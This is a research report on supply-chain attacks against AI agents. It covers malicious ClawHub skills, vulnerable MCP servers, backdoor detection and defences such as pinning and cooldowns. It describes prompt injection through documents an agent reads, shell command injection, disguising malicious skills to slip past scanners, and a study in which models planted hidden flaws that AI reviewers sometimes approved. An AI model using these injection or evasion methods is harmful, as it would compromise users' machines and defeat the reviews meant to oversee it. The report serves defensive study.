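Most of the evidence on malicious components comes from ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill there. Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's response team, reports in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone.

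A day later the security company Koi announced that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub (11.9 percent) were malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign. The percentage therefore describes a small registry just after a mass upload and is a poor guide to what a user would find there in an ordinary week.

In most of the skills that Koi labelled malicious, the documentation told users to install a helper program first. That program was the malware, and the skill itself contained none. On Macs, the malware was a password stealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a false prerequisite of this kind in 607 (86.3 percent) of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. A few of Koi's cases were closer to a conventional backdoor. Two skills for a betting market had working search code with one extra line, about 180 lines in, that gave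 the attacker remote control of the machine whenever someone ran a search.

Many of the 341 were also copies. Koi's list includes 28 "auto-updater" skills, most of which differ only in the random ending of their names. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an old snapshot of the registry and likewise counts each republished copy separately, so both totals measure uploads rather than distinct attacks.

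By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share fell to 7.7 percent. The share among skills available that day was probably lower, because Koi seems to have kept a running total and ClawHub had been removing malicious skills since the start of the month.

Antiy CERT published the larger figure, 1,184, on 5 February, eleven days before Koi published its count of 824. Antiy's figure covers every malicious package in ClawHub's upload history, including those no longer available. Antiy traced 677 packages to one account and 390 to another. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a later academic audit, confirmed about half as many skills from the same two accounts, 354 and 198. Antiy may have counted repeated uploads of the same skill, although it doesn't say so.

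Later papers give the wrong percentages for these counts. *SkillGate* (2026) calls the 1,184 packages roughly 20 percent of listed skills, although many were no longer listed. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim that "over 800" malicious skills made up roughly 20 percent of the registry. That would require a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Koi had scanned more than 10,700.

Audits that used different samples and stricter definitions found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers had confirmed. *ClawdPwned* judged skills against a standard list of security risks for language models.

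| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | 7.7% |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | ClawHub's upload history, total not given | 1,184 packages | Unknown |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 "likely malicious" | 1.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, April snapshot | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |
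| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 from public registries | 157 | 0.2% |

Two accounts published 88 percent of the 627 malicious skills in the April snapshot. Without them, 75 malicious skills remain, or about 0.1 percent of the snapshot. One or two accounts can therefore greatly change a registry's rate of malicious skills.

The number of skills a scanner flags is a poor estimate of how many are malicious. The scanner behind the April audit flagged 2,473 skills, and the researchers confirmed about a quarter of them as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) had a higher confirmation rate, with 400 of 620 flagged skills confirmed across seven registries.

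ClawHub has removed most of the skills the auditors found, and by 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in its records. It also began screening skills after the February reports, which stopped many crude attacks but not all. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills between February and May that the screening had not blocked. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

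### Listings, downloads and installations

A skill's listing doesn't show that anyone used it, and its download count is only slightly better evidence. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Silverfort found in March that anyone could raise a skill's download count on ClawHub without logging in. They used the flaw to push their own test skill to the top of the rankings. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the ClawHavoc attackers had also inflated their skills' downloads and ratings.

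Tencent says OpenClaw favours the most downloaded skills when it chooses one on its own, so fake downloads can lead to real installations. But installing a typical ClawHavoc skill did not by itself infect the machine, because someone still had to follow the instructions and run the helper program. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still online with 14,285 downloads in total, and nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a theft.

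### Accidental flaws in skills

The most thorough study of accidental flaws is *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested plugin hooks. The researchers collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and looked for flaws an attacker could exploit through prompt injection. They assumed the attacker controls a web page, document or email that the agent reads, but can't change the skill.

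Exact dependency versions could be determined for only 3,128 skills, because most skills contain no code or don't declare their dependencies. Among these, 1,555 (49.6 percent) relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. Those 1,555 are 3.2 percent of the whole registry, so the 49.6 percent figure should not be applied to all skills.

In 78.3 percent of the affected skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill, and a fixed version nearly always existed by then. Five authors had included lists of everything installed on their own computers, and those lists accounted for 85.8 percent of the vulnerable Python package versions that authors had specified exactly. Six months later, 55 percent of the affected skills had a new release, but authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7 percent of the cases that the researchers could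 check.

#### Which flaws an agent can reach

A vulnerable package is dangerous only if the attacker's input reaches its faulty code. Suppose a skill uses an image library to resize photos, and the library has a flaw in a function for evaluating formulas. If the skill never calls that function, a malicious photo can't exploit the flaw through the skill.

Working by hand, Li and colleagues recorded the faulty function and the input that triggers it for each published vulnerability, then looked for a path from the agent's input to that function. They found such a path in 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0 percent). Many of the other skills listed packages that they never loaded or needed only for development.

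The researchers also examined the skills' own code for places where input from the agent could run as a command. Their scanner flagged 848 skills, and manual review confirmed an exploitable path in 315. One of these, a travel skill, inserted city names into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could send an email with a command in place of the city name. A smaller group of skills printed passwords or keys in their output, which the scaffolding adds to the model's input.

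| Type of warning | Skills flagged | Confirmed by manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency with a known vulnerability | 1,555 | 47 (3.0%) |
| Agent input may run as a command | 848 | 315 (37.1%) |
| Skill may print a credential | 433 | 22 (5.1%) |

Someone who investigated 100 dependency warnings would expect to find about three reachable flaws, compared with 37 for the same number of command warnings. The dependency flaws were also less serious on average. Only five of the 47 skills had the type of flaw that would help an attacker take over an agent or get past its security, such as by running code or bypassing a login. Most of the others had flaws that could leak a password only under special conditions, or could crash or stall the program.

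Li and colleagues therefore advise registries to rank flaws in a skill's own code above dependency warnings, and to drop warnings about packages the skill never loads. Updating an old dependency is still sensible when it is easy, because the next version of the skill might call the faulty function.

This reasoning doesn't apply to malicious dependencies, which can run even if the skill never calls them, as LiteLLM's startup files did. Li and colleagues excluded three warnings about malicious releases from their reachability count.

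#### What happened with a live agent

The researchers then ran 200 of the flagged skills with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They planted a harmless test command in material the agent had to read, sometimes with an instruction to pass it on unchanged. The command ran in 97 of the 200 cases (48.5 percent).

In 95 of those cases, however, the agent was at fault. To start a skill, the agent wrote a command that contained text from the document and passed it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell treats certain marked text inside a command as a separate command and runs it first, so the test command finished before the skill started. Manual review had found no exploitable flaw in 56 of the 97 skills.

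To separate the two causes, the researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks with a tool that passed the text to the skill literally, without a shell. The command then ran in only 10 skills, or 5.0 percent of the original 200, and all 10 had confirmed flaws. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers didn't retest 18 skills that had failed because a required package was missing.

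Neither percentage describes skills in general, because the sample included only skills the scanner had flagged. Newer models might also refuse more often. In a small pilot, the larger GPT-4o refused text that was obviously code, but the researchers expect a stronger model to miss attacks that resemble an ordinary date or web address. The shell problem is probably the more useful finding, because it also affects harmless skills and one change to the agent removes most of it.

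### MCP servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a census of the official MCP registry from August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan could fetch and scan the code of 14,353. The scanner raised at least one high-severity warning for 11.1 percent of those.

Kraishan then checked a sample of warnings by hand and multiplied the share of servers with each type of warning by the share of checked warnings that were real. For flaws that let an attacker run commands, 1.06 percent of servers had a warning, but only 7 of the 42 that Kraishan checked were real. The corrected rate is

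1.06% × 7/42 ≈ 0.18%

Applying the same correction to all types reduces the high-severity rate from 11.1 to about 7.6 percent. Most of that comes from servers that accept connections too freely, for example from any machine on the network or without a login. One person did all the checking, and Kraishan didn't run the servers, so these are likely flaws rather than proven attacks.

The scanner found no server with openly malicious instructions in its tool descriptions, though researchers have often demonstrated this attack. It would have missed disguised instructions, and it didn't look for code like the extra line in postmark-mcp, so the census can't show how many MCP servers are malicious.

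A server can also change after someone has checked it. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6 percent changed their description or the place they pointed to while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's network address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor an installed agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Servers on the open internet also appear and disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that the number of live servers it could confirm fell by 41.6 percent in three days.

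Two other surveys show how much the method affects the result:

- Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws in 10,121 servers collected in 2025. They tested 150 reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124. Some flaws appeared only when an attacker combined tools. One server refused to run a delete command, for instance, but another of its tools could write that command into a file, which the first tool would then run. Several reports can describe the same flaw, so the total is not a count of vulnerable servers.
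- Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, found that 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4 percent) could access files although their stated purpose wasn't file handling. Many had good reasons, such as saving notes. By running selected servers, the researchers confirmed 150 cases in which a tool exposed files outside its proper scope.

### Dependencies between skills

A skill can tell the agent to use other skills, which may need packages or skills of their own. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced these links through 1.43 million public skills collected in June. Of these skills, 8.9 percent depended directly on another skill, 15.5 percent on a software package and 22.3 percent on an outside service.

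Skills inherited 71.9 percent of their npm dependencies and 73.3 percent of their PyPI dependencies through other skills. In an extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named no packages, so a reviewer who read only that skill would have missed the 1,754 packages it inherited through the three other skills it named.

Only 1.4 percent of skills had a field for listing dependencies, so the researchers had to recover many dependencies from ordinary sentences and commands. This suggests that Li and colleagues missed many dependencies by scanning only skills with a proper list. But an inherited package may never be installed, because the agent may not follow the instruction that leads to it.

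A malicious component can remain in these chains after it is removed from its registry. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, one of the ClawHavoc skills, in a GitHub repository where other skills could still lead to it. Another repository still referred to postmark-mcp, the email server that npm had stopped offering in 2025. In all, 194 skills were linked to a skill that security companies had publicly reported as malicious, 26 of them only through a dependency. These links are reasons to investigate but don't confirm an infection.

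### What nobody has counted

Auditors can count only the backdoors they recognise. The known malicious skills are mostly crude and come from a few busy accounts, which may be why auditors found them. Someone who hid one harmful line in a single useful skill would barely affect any of these totals. An audit that runs each skill once could also miss a backdoor that activates only on a trigger.

Public scans also leave out the private skills and MCP servers that companies write for their own staff, because outsiders can't access them. Even in the public MCP registry, Kraishan had no code for a third of the servers. The public data don't show whether private components are safer because fewer strangers can publish them, or less safe because fewer people check them.

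No one has a reliable figure for total losses. Tencent puts the damage from ClawHavoc at about 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but gives no source for either number. A reliable total would require reports from victims, but someone whose password was stolen by a fake helper program may never connect the theft to a skill.

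## Can a backdoor be found before it runs?

Users discovered the March backdoor in LiteLLM only after it had run. Several kinds of checks could find such code earlier. Each examines something different and has gaps that an attacker can plan for.

### What each check examines

In the invented Bluefin backdoor described earlier, a few lines of scaffolding steal the cloud key of anyone who opens a project named Bluefin.

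The most common check compares a program's dependencies with a list of known vulnerabilities. Most lists identify each flaw by its CVE number, a label in a public catalogue. An entry appears only after someone has found and reported the flaw. The check works well for accidental flaws, because an old mistake may still be on thousands of machines when its entry appears. Whoever wrote the Bluefin backdoor won't report it, so a new release that contains it passes the check. Some backdoors never get an entry. In 2021, attackers added one to the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, explain that it never got a CVE number because the project caught it before any official release.

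A pattern scanner searches files for suspicious text, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. It is fast, and it would probably flag the Bluefin code for opening the file that contains the cloud key. But legitimate cloud tools open the same file, so they can trigger the same warning, and an attacker who has a copy of the scanner can keep rewriting the code until the warning disappears.

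Data-flow analysis traces where data comes from and where it ends up. It could connect the key to the outgoing message even if they were handled in different files. It can lose track of data that passes through another program or through text the model writes. It also can't flag a wrong destination unless someone has listed the right ones. With postmark-mcp, the fake email server, every email had to go to Postmark anyway, and only the extra recipient was wrong.

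A sandbox trial runs the program in an isolated environment with fake passwords and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. Disguising the code helps the attacker less here, because the code still has to act. But the Bluefin code does nothing in a sandbox without a project named Bluefin.

A human or language-model reviewer can ask why the scaffolding treats one project's name differently from all others. Review is the most direct way to question the code's purpose, but the reviewer has to read the right lines, and suspicious code often has an innocent explanation. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on a meeting of industry practitioners, describes the intent behind a change as hard to judge. Several participants said they treat every change as potentially malicious.

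(Backdoors in a model's weights need the separate scanning methods described earlier.)

### XZ Utils: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, pressed the lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer too.

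In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor split into several pieces. The harmful code was in two compressed test files in the public repository, where it did nothing by itself. The script that unpacked it was only in the release archive, the bundle of files that Linux distributors download and build from. A reviewer of the repository would have seen nothing that used the two test files, and odd test files are normal for a compression tool.

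The script added the code only when it was run to build an installable package for certain common Linux systems. The finished backdoor changed OpenSSH, the program people use to log in to remote servers, so that anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the server. It could reach OpenSSH because several distributions had indirectly linked that program to XZ.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ backdoor while testing a development version of Debian. Logins were using an unexpected amount of processor time, and a memory-checking tool reported errors. Freund traced both problems to XZ and published the finding on 29 March 2024. Most affected systems were still development versions, so distributors could withdraw the compromised release before it spread widely.

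The backdoor got a CVE number only after this discovery. Copies were then easy to find because anyone could search for the two affected version numbers. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found at least 35 Docker images that still contained an affected version.

Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool to catch backdoors when a change or a release arrives. For ten minutes, Lily feeds the new version automatically varied inputs and records which types of request each input makes the program send to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce. For example, a backdoor once planted in the file-transfer program vsFTPd gave full control of the machine to anyone who entered a smiley as the username. The smiley would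 stand out because it starts a command shell, which ordinary usernames don't do.

In tests, Lily detected on average 90 percent of 13 backdoored changes and 83 percent of 50 backdoored releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of safe changes and 4.3 percent of safe releases. Kokkonis and colleagues believe it would have stopped three real attacks, including those on PHP and vsFTPd. They don't list XZ, which would have been hard to detect because varied inputs would not produce the attacker's private key and the backdoor took effect inside OpenSSH rather than in XZ's own tools.

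### A backdoor that is in no source code

The XZ backdoor was present in the files that distributors received, but the compiler backdoor Ken Thompson described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* can survive after its source code is removed. A compiler turns source code into machine code. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so building a new version of one requires a working copy of an older version.

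1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting program as the official compiler, and restores the original, clean source code.
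4. Someone later builds a new compiler from the clean source, using the installed one. The installed compiler recognises what it is compiling and inserts both rules again.

From then on, neither the login program's source nor the compiler's source contains the password, but every new copy of the login program accepts it. Rebuilding everything from source doesn't remove the backdoor, because the rebuild uses the compromised compiler.

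David A. Wheeler published a practical reply in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. The method, diverse double-compiling, uses an unrelated compiler to check the suspect one. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the suspect compiler, and T the unrelated compiler. Write X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s. The tester first confirms that the suspect compiler reproduces itself, so that A(s) = A, and then computes

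B = T(s)

C = B(s)

B will not match A, because T translates the same source into different machine code. But if A has not been tampered with, A and B are translations of the same program and should produce the same output from the same source, so C should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's rules, C will differ from A, because A inserts the rules when it compiles s and B has none to insert.

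T can be a poor compiler, and can even contain backdoors, as long as none of them would affect s in the same way. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant matching rules in both compilers without knowing which second compiler a tester might choose. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been corrupted on purpose. The test detected the corruption.

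A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that source. A mismatch can have harmless causes, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output.

### What reproducible builds add

A project has reproducible builds if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file. To make this possible, developers remove details that vary between builds, such as dates and folder names. Independent people can then rebuild a release and compare hashes. If one result differs, someone may have tampered with a build machine or with the file after it was built.

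This check would have worked well against the March attack on LiteLLM, because a rebuild from the clean source code on GitHub would not have contained the malicious code. It would have helped less with XZ, because distributors who rebuilt from Jia Tan's release archive would all have got the same backdoored result. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but release archives of such projects normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

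Reproducible builds alone don't solve the problem Thompson described either, since everyone who rebuilds with the same compromised compiler gets the same compromised file. But they make Wheeler's test practical, because it depends on identical source producing identical output.

### How well scanners find malicious skills

Few users of agents will rebuild their compilers, but many could scan a skill. *MalSkillBench* tested nine scanners, some in two versions, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones from ClawHub. Researchers generated most of the malicious skills with a model, and kept only the generated skills that showed harmful behaviour in a sandbox. The table shows six of the twelve results.

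| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The false alarms matter because malicious skills are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 skills is malicious, close to the rate in the April audit of ClawHub. Among 10,000 skills, the Sentry scanner would flag about 98 of the 100 malicious ones and about 2,300 harmless ones, so only about 4 percent of the skills it flagged would be malicious. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate test, found the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

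Scanners also did worse when the attack was in the instructions rather than the code. Tencent's scanner caught 99.2 percent of skills with malicious code but 74.8 percent of those with malicious instructions. In the detailed results of *MalSkillBench*, Sentry caught 97.6 percent of the instruction attacks. The paper's summary describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on these attacks, but that weakness belongs to the other scanners. Even Sentry's result may not hold for carefully worded text. When Liu and colleagues tested two scanners, both missed all the original prose-only skills and caught at most a third of the reworded versions.

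The choice of test skills can reverse the ranking of scanners. VirusTotal caught 87.9 percent of the 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. Most of those skills led to known malware, which antivirus programs recognise. But VirusTotal caught only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials.

VirusTotal did even worse on new code, missing all 1,300 purpose-built malicious tools in tests by Hu and colleagues. Cisco's scanner for MCP servers caught 93 to 99 percent of the tools that contacted an outside server, depending on the behaviour, but at most 9 percent of those that did their damage locally, such as by deleting files or poisoning the agent's memory. Combining all six scanners caught more tools but also flagged over half of the harmless projects in every category. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found nothing malicious.

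### Authors who try to hide

Most published skills were not written to defeat a particular scanner, but scanners can still miss malicious ones. *Surviving the Router* (2026) tested scanners on attack packages designed to get an agent to choose and run them, not to avoid detection. The rules-only versions of two scanners missed every package, and the best version with a language model missed 5 of 24.

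In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub and tried to hide them from scanners by changing how the harmful parts looked or where they were stored, without changing what those parts did. With the more thorough of two methods, each of eight scanners missed over 90 percent of the skills it had originally flagged. The altered skills remained as useful to the agent as the originals, so a user would not have noticed a loss of quality.

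Their own detector runs each skill in a sandbox and uses data-flow analysis. When the skill tries to read a password file, the sandbox supplies a labelled fake. If the label, or data derived from the fake, reaches an unapproved server, the detector reports a theft. The label stays attached even when the data passes through the model's text. Without this tracking, the detector caught about as many attacks, but its false alarms rose from 2 to 16 percent because it could no longer distinguish merely suspicious traffic from traffic that carried a secret.

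On 622 real malicious skills, the detector caught 87.6 percent of the originals and between 83.8 and 90.5 percent of the disguised versions. Cisco's scanner fell from 98.6 percent on the originals to about 10 percent on disguised versions. Most of the detector's misses occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but never carried it out, which left nothing to observe. In other cases, the skill needed an account or a server that the sandbox didn't provide, or the trial ran out of time. An attacker could exploit any of these gaps. The study didn't test skills designed to recognise a sandbox or wait for a particular victim.

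In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) also found that trial runs added the most information. Their system gives a language model the skill's text, warnings from pattern rules and a record of a trial run in a sandbox. It caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, when used with a language model, also caught 68 but flagged 40 of the harmless ones. The system avoids running the most dangerous steps and records that the skill called for them. Results can vary between runs because an agent chooses which steps to try, so Truong-Le and colleagues warn that one clean run does not show that a skill is safe.

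### Language models as reviewers

Language models now find many accidental vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence that they can find backdoors. A programmer who introduces a bug by accident isn't trying to mislead the reviewer. A backdoor also may not contain an error, since code that accepts a secret password, for example, works as its author intended.

Fewer tests cover deliberate attacks. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a language model correctly classified all 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills. With only 22 harmless skills, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13 percent, and *SkillVetBench* warns that a test of 100 skills can't prove the model is always right.

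In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had six models hide exploitable flaws in maintenance work on 14 widely used open-source libraries. For each flaw, the model also wrote an input that made the program crash. Three reviewing agents then received the code without that input and had to find and repair the flaw. The researchers ran the input again afterwards and gave a reviewer credit only if the attack no longer worked.

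As reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 85 percent of 1,088 attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped 88 percent and GPT-6-Sol stopped 91 percent. When the attacker made a single change to complete an ordinary task, at most 2.3 percent of attacks survived. When the attacker spread the flaw over a series of 50 to 199 genuine changes, between 17 and 24 percent survived, depending on the reviewer. In one case, the attacker removed two safety checks in changes that were far apart. Sonnet 5 opened both changes, ran the tests and approved them as a "pure optimization".

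Sonnet 5 caught more attacks when it received less surrounding code. On the same 143 attacks, it caught 90 percent when it received only the altered changes and those that depended on them, but 80 percent when it received the full history. Using more than one reviewer also helped. Only 28 attacks got past all three reviewers, and a reviewer from another company caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed.

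These flaws were deliberate, which makes the study more relevant to backdoors than a study of accidental bugs. But all of them were memory errors, and the instructions told the reviewers to look for memory errors. Finding a backdoor is harder when the reviewer doesn't know what kind to expect, so the catch rates for a secret password or a hidden recipient could well be lower.

Finding backdoors without source code is harder still. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives agents compiled programs of about 40 megabytes and standard tools for taking them apart. When Quesma introduced the test in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 49 percent. A later ranking lists that model second, and stronger models have appeared since, so 49 percent is not the current limit.

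### The gap between the check and the run

A check applies only to the files examined, and the agent may later load different ones. An author can update a plugin after it is approved, an intruder can alter the copy on a user's disk, and a registry entry can start pointing to another server.

In May 2026, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, proposed a system called SIGIL that ties each approval to one exact version of a skill. The author submits the skill with a list of the permissions it needs, and the registry computes an identifier:

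ID = H(content, author, previous version, time)

Because H is a hash, altering a skill changes its identifier. At least five auditors then examine the skill using any method they like. Each auditor's vote counts in proportion to their record, and approval requires, for example, 60 percent of the weighted vote. Auditors also put up a deposit, which they can lose if a skill they approved later proves malicious.

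The registry stores the approved version in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each time the agent tries to use the skill, a loader checks that the content matches this record and that the user has allowed the listed permissions. If the content differs, the loader blocks it. An update gets a new identifier and has to pass a new audit, while users keep the old version.

The researchers altered 50 clean skills in five ways each, and the loader blocked all 250 altered copies. A hash comparison should catch any change, so this result shows that the software works rather than that the auditors judge well. When the researchers submitted the same copies as new versions, the auditors rejected 95.1 percent, and the remaining dozen or so would have received a valid seal.

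In a separate test of audit quality, combining six automated methods by vote gave 97.6 percent accuracy on 1,079 skills, compared with 96.0 percent for the best single method. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they selected these skills partly by using scanner results, which may make scanner-based methods look more accurate than they are.

Checking the seal takes less than half a millisecond, plus about 50 to 160 milliseconds to fetch the record. Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed, because the protection works only if the agent's developer makes this loader the only way to load a skill. The seal covers only the skill's own files, so a skill that passed its audit and later downloaded malware would still have a valid seal, although its permission list might limit what the skill could reach.

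### What is affordable to find

A registry can afford to catch known malware and most crude new attacks. Ji and colleagues' detector took about two and a half minutes per skill, so scanning the 66,157 skills in the April snapshot of ClawHub would take about 2,800 hours of computer time, or a little more than a day on 100 machines. If the 2 percent false-alarm rate held, people would then have to review about 1,300 harmless skills along with the malicious ones. That review would probably cost more than the computing.

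Tampering between the source code and the release is also practical to detect if the project has reproducible builds and someone independent rebuilds it. Wheeler's test can detect a compromised compiler, but it requires specialist work and a suitable second compiler. It makes sense for maintainers of a compiler or a Linux distribution, but hardly for someone choosing an agent.

No practical check reliably finds a backdoor that activates only for a secret key or a particular victim, fetches its harmful part after inspection, or does something that looks like the tool's normal job. Careful review offers the best chance of catching these, but defenders have to repeat it for every release. Attackers can also test new code against the public scanners repeatedly before publishing it.

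## What limits the damage from a compromised component?

Since no check catches every backdoor, users also need defences that work before anyone knows a component is malicious. Some control which releases reach a machine, and others limit what the code can do once it is running.

### Exact versions and hashes

Most projects accept a range of versions of each dependency, such as any later release marked as compatible. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) points out that these ranges let a malicious release spread quickly, because installers accept it automatically. Pinning, which replaces the range with one exact version, kept roughly half of LiteLLM installs clean during the March attack.

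Whoever controls a version label may be able to attach it to different code, so naming a version doesn't guarantee getting the same code each time. The attackers who compromised the Trivy scanner moved 76 of its version tags, so projects that had named a version still got malware. For about two and a half hours in October, people who ran LiteLLM's Docker images under the tags "latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious build, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. An existing release on PyPI could also gain a new file later, such as a build for another type of machine. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

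Pinning by hash removes this weakness. A lock file records the version and hash of every package a project needs, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects any file whose hash differs. PyPI warns that the popular command "pip freeze" doesn't produce such a file, since it records only names and versions. For components on GitHub, developers can specify the hash of a specific commit instead of a tag. Projects that had pinned Trivy this way before the attack would have kept running the clean version.

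Checking a file against a recorded hash shows whether the file has changed, so it doesn't help if the file was already compromised when the hash was recorded. A developer who refreshed a lock file between 10:39 and 13:11 UTC on 24 March could have recorded the hash of the backdoored LiteLLM. The installer would then have checked every later copy against that hash and accepted only the backdoored version.

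Users who pin a version also miss fixes. Anyone who stayed on the last LiteLLM release before the March attack avoided the backdoor but kept a flaw in how the gateway checks users' keys, which let an attacker's input run as a database command. LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 as affected. ReversingLabs quotes Vishal Agarwal, chief technology officer of Averlo, as saying that "patch fast and pin tight" are in "structural conflict". Developers who use a package have to resolve that conflict themselves by deciding when to move each pin.

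### Waiting before an update

With a waiting period, often called a cooldown, the installer ignores releases younger than a set age. If a build server with a 24-hour wait had requested the newest LiteLLM at noon on 24 March, the installer would have skipped both malicious versions, which were less than two hours old, and installed the newest release from before noon on the 23rd. By noon on the 25th, when the malicious versions would have been old enough to install, PyPI had long since removed them.

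Waiting before installing a new release protects users from a malicious one if someone gets it withdrawn before the wait ends. But when the release is an urgent fix, waiting also extends the time users spend on a vulnerable version by the length of the wait.

| Release | Time until withdrawal or disclosure | 24-hour wait | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Avoids it | Avoids it |
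| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | About 11 h | Avoids it, if the marketplace offers a wait | Avoids it, if the marketplace offers a wait |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, February 2024 | At least four weeks | Installs it | Installs it |
| A repair for a flaw that criminals already exploit | Never withdrawn | One more day of exposure | Three more days of exposure |

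Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing new versions of dependencies, now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary update. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases this default on 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, most of which a wait could have filtered out. In one of these attacks, in September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages with more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were online for about two hours. Datadog Security Labs concludes that a one-day wait would also have blocked the malicious versions of Axios, another popular npm package.

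*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the argument of the developer William Woodruff, who estimated that a seven-day wait would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 percent. He based this on ten prominent attacks, including the one on XZ. His sample and GitHub's contain only discovered attacks, and they probably overrepresent those discovered quickly, since a backdoor that is still dormant can't appear in either. An attacker who knows that many users wait three days can also write code that does nothing for four days. The estimate is therefore better evidence about recent, easily noticed credential theft than about patient attacks like the one on XZ.

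The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is that it delays urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip the wait for security updates by default, and PyPI advises users to pair any wait with a scanner that watches for such updates. Commenters on Brockmeier's article disagreed about whether an attacker could abuse this exception by labelling malware as a security fix. One noted that anybody can request an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Another replied that an attacker would be unlikely to want that much attention on a malicious upload.

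They also disagreed about how much a delay matters. One argued that most reported flaws are irrelevant to most systems because other protections cover them. That may be true, but another pointed out that most users can't tell which flaws are the exceptions.

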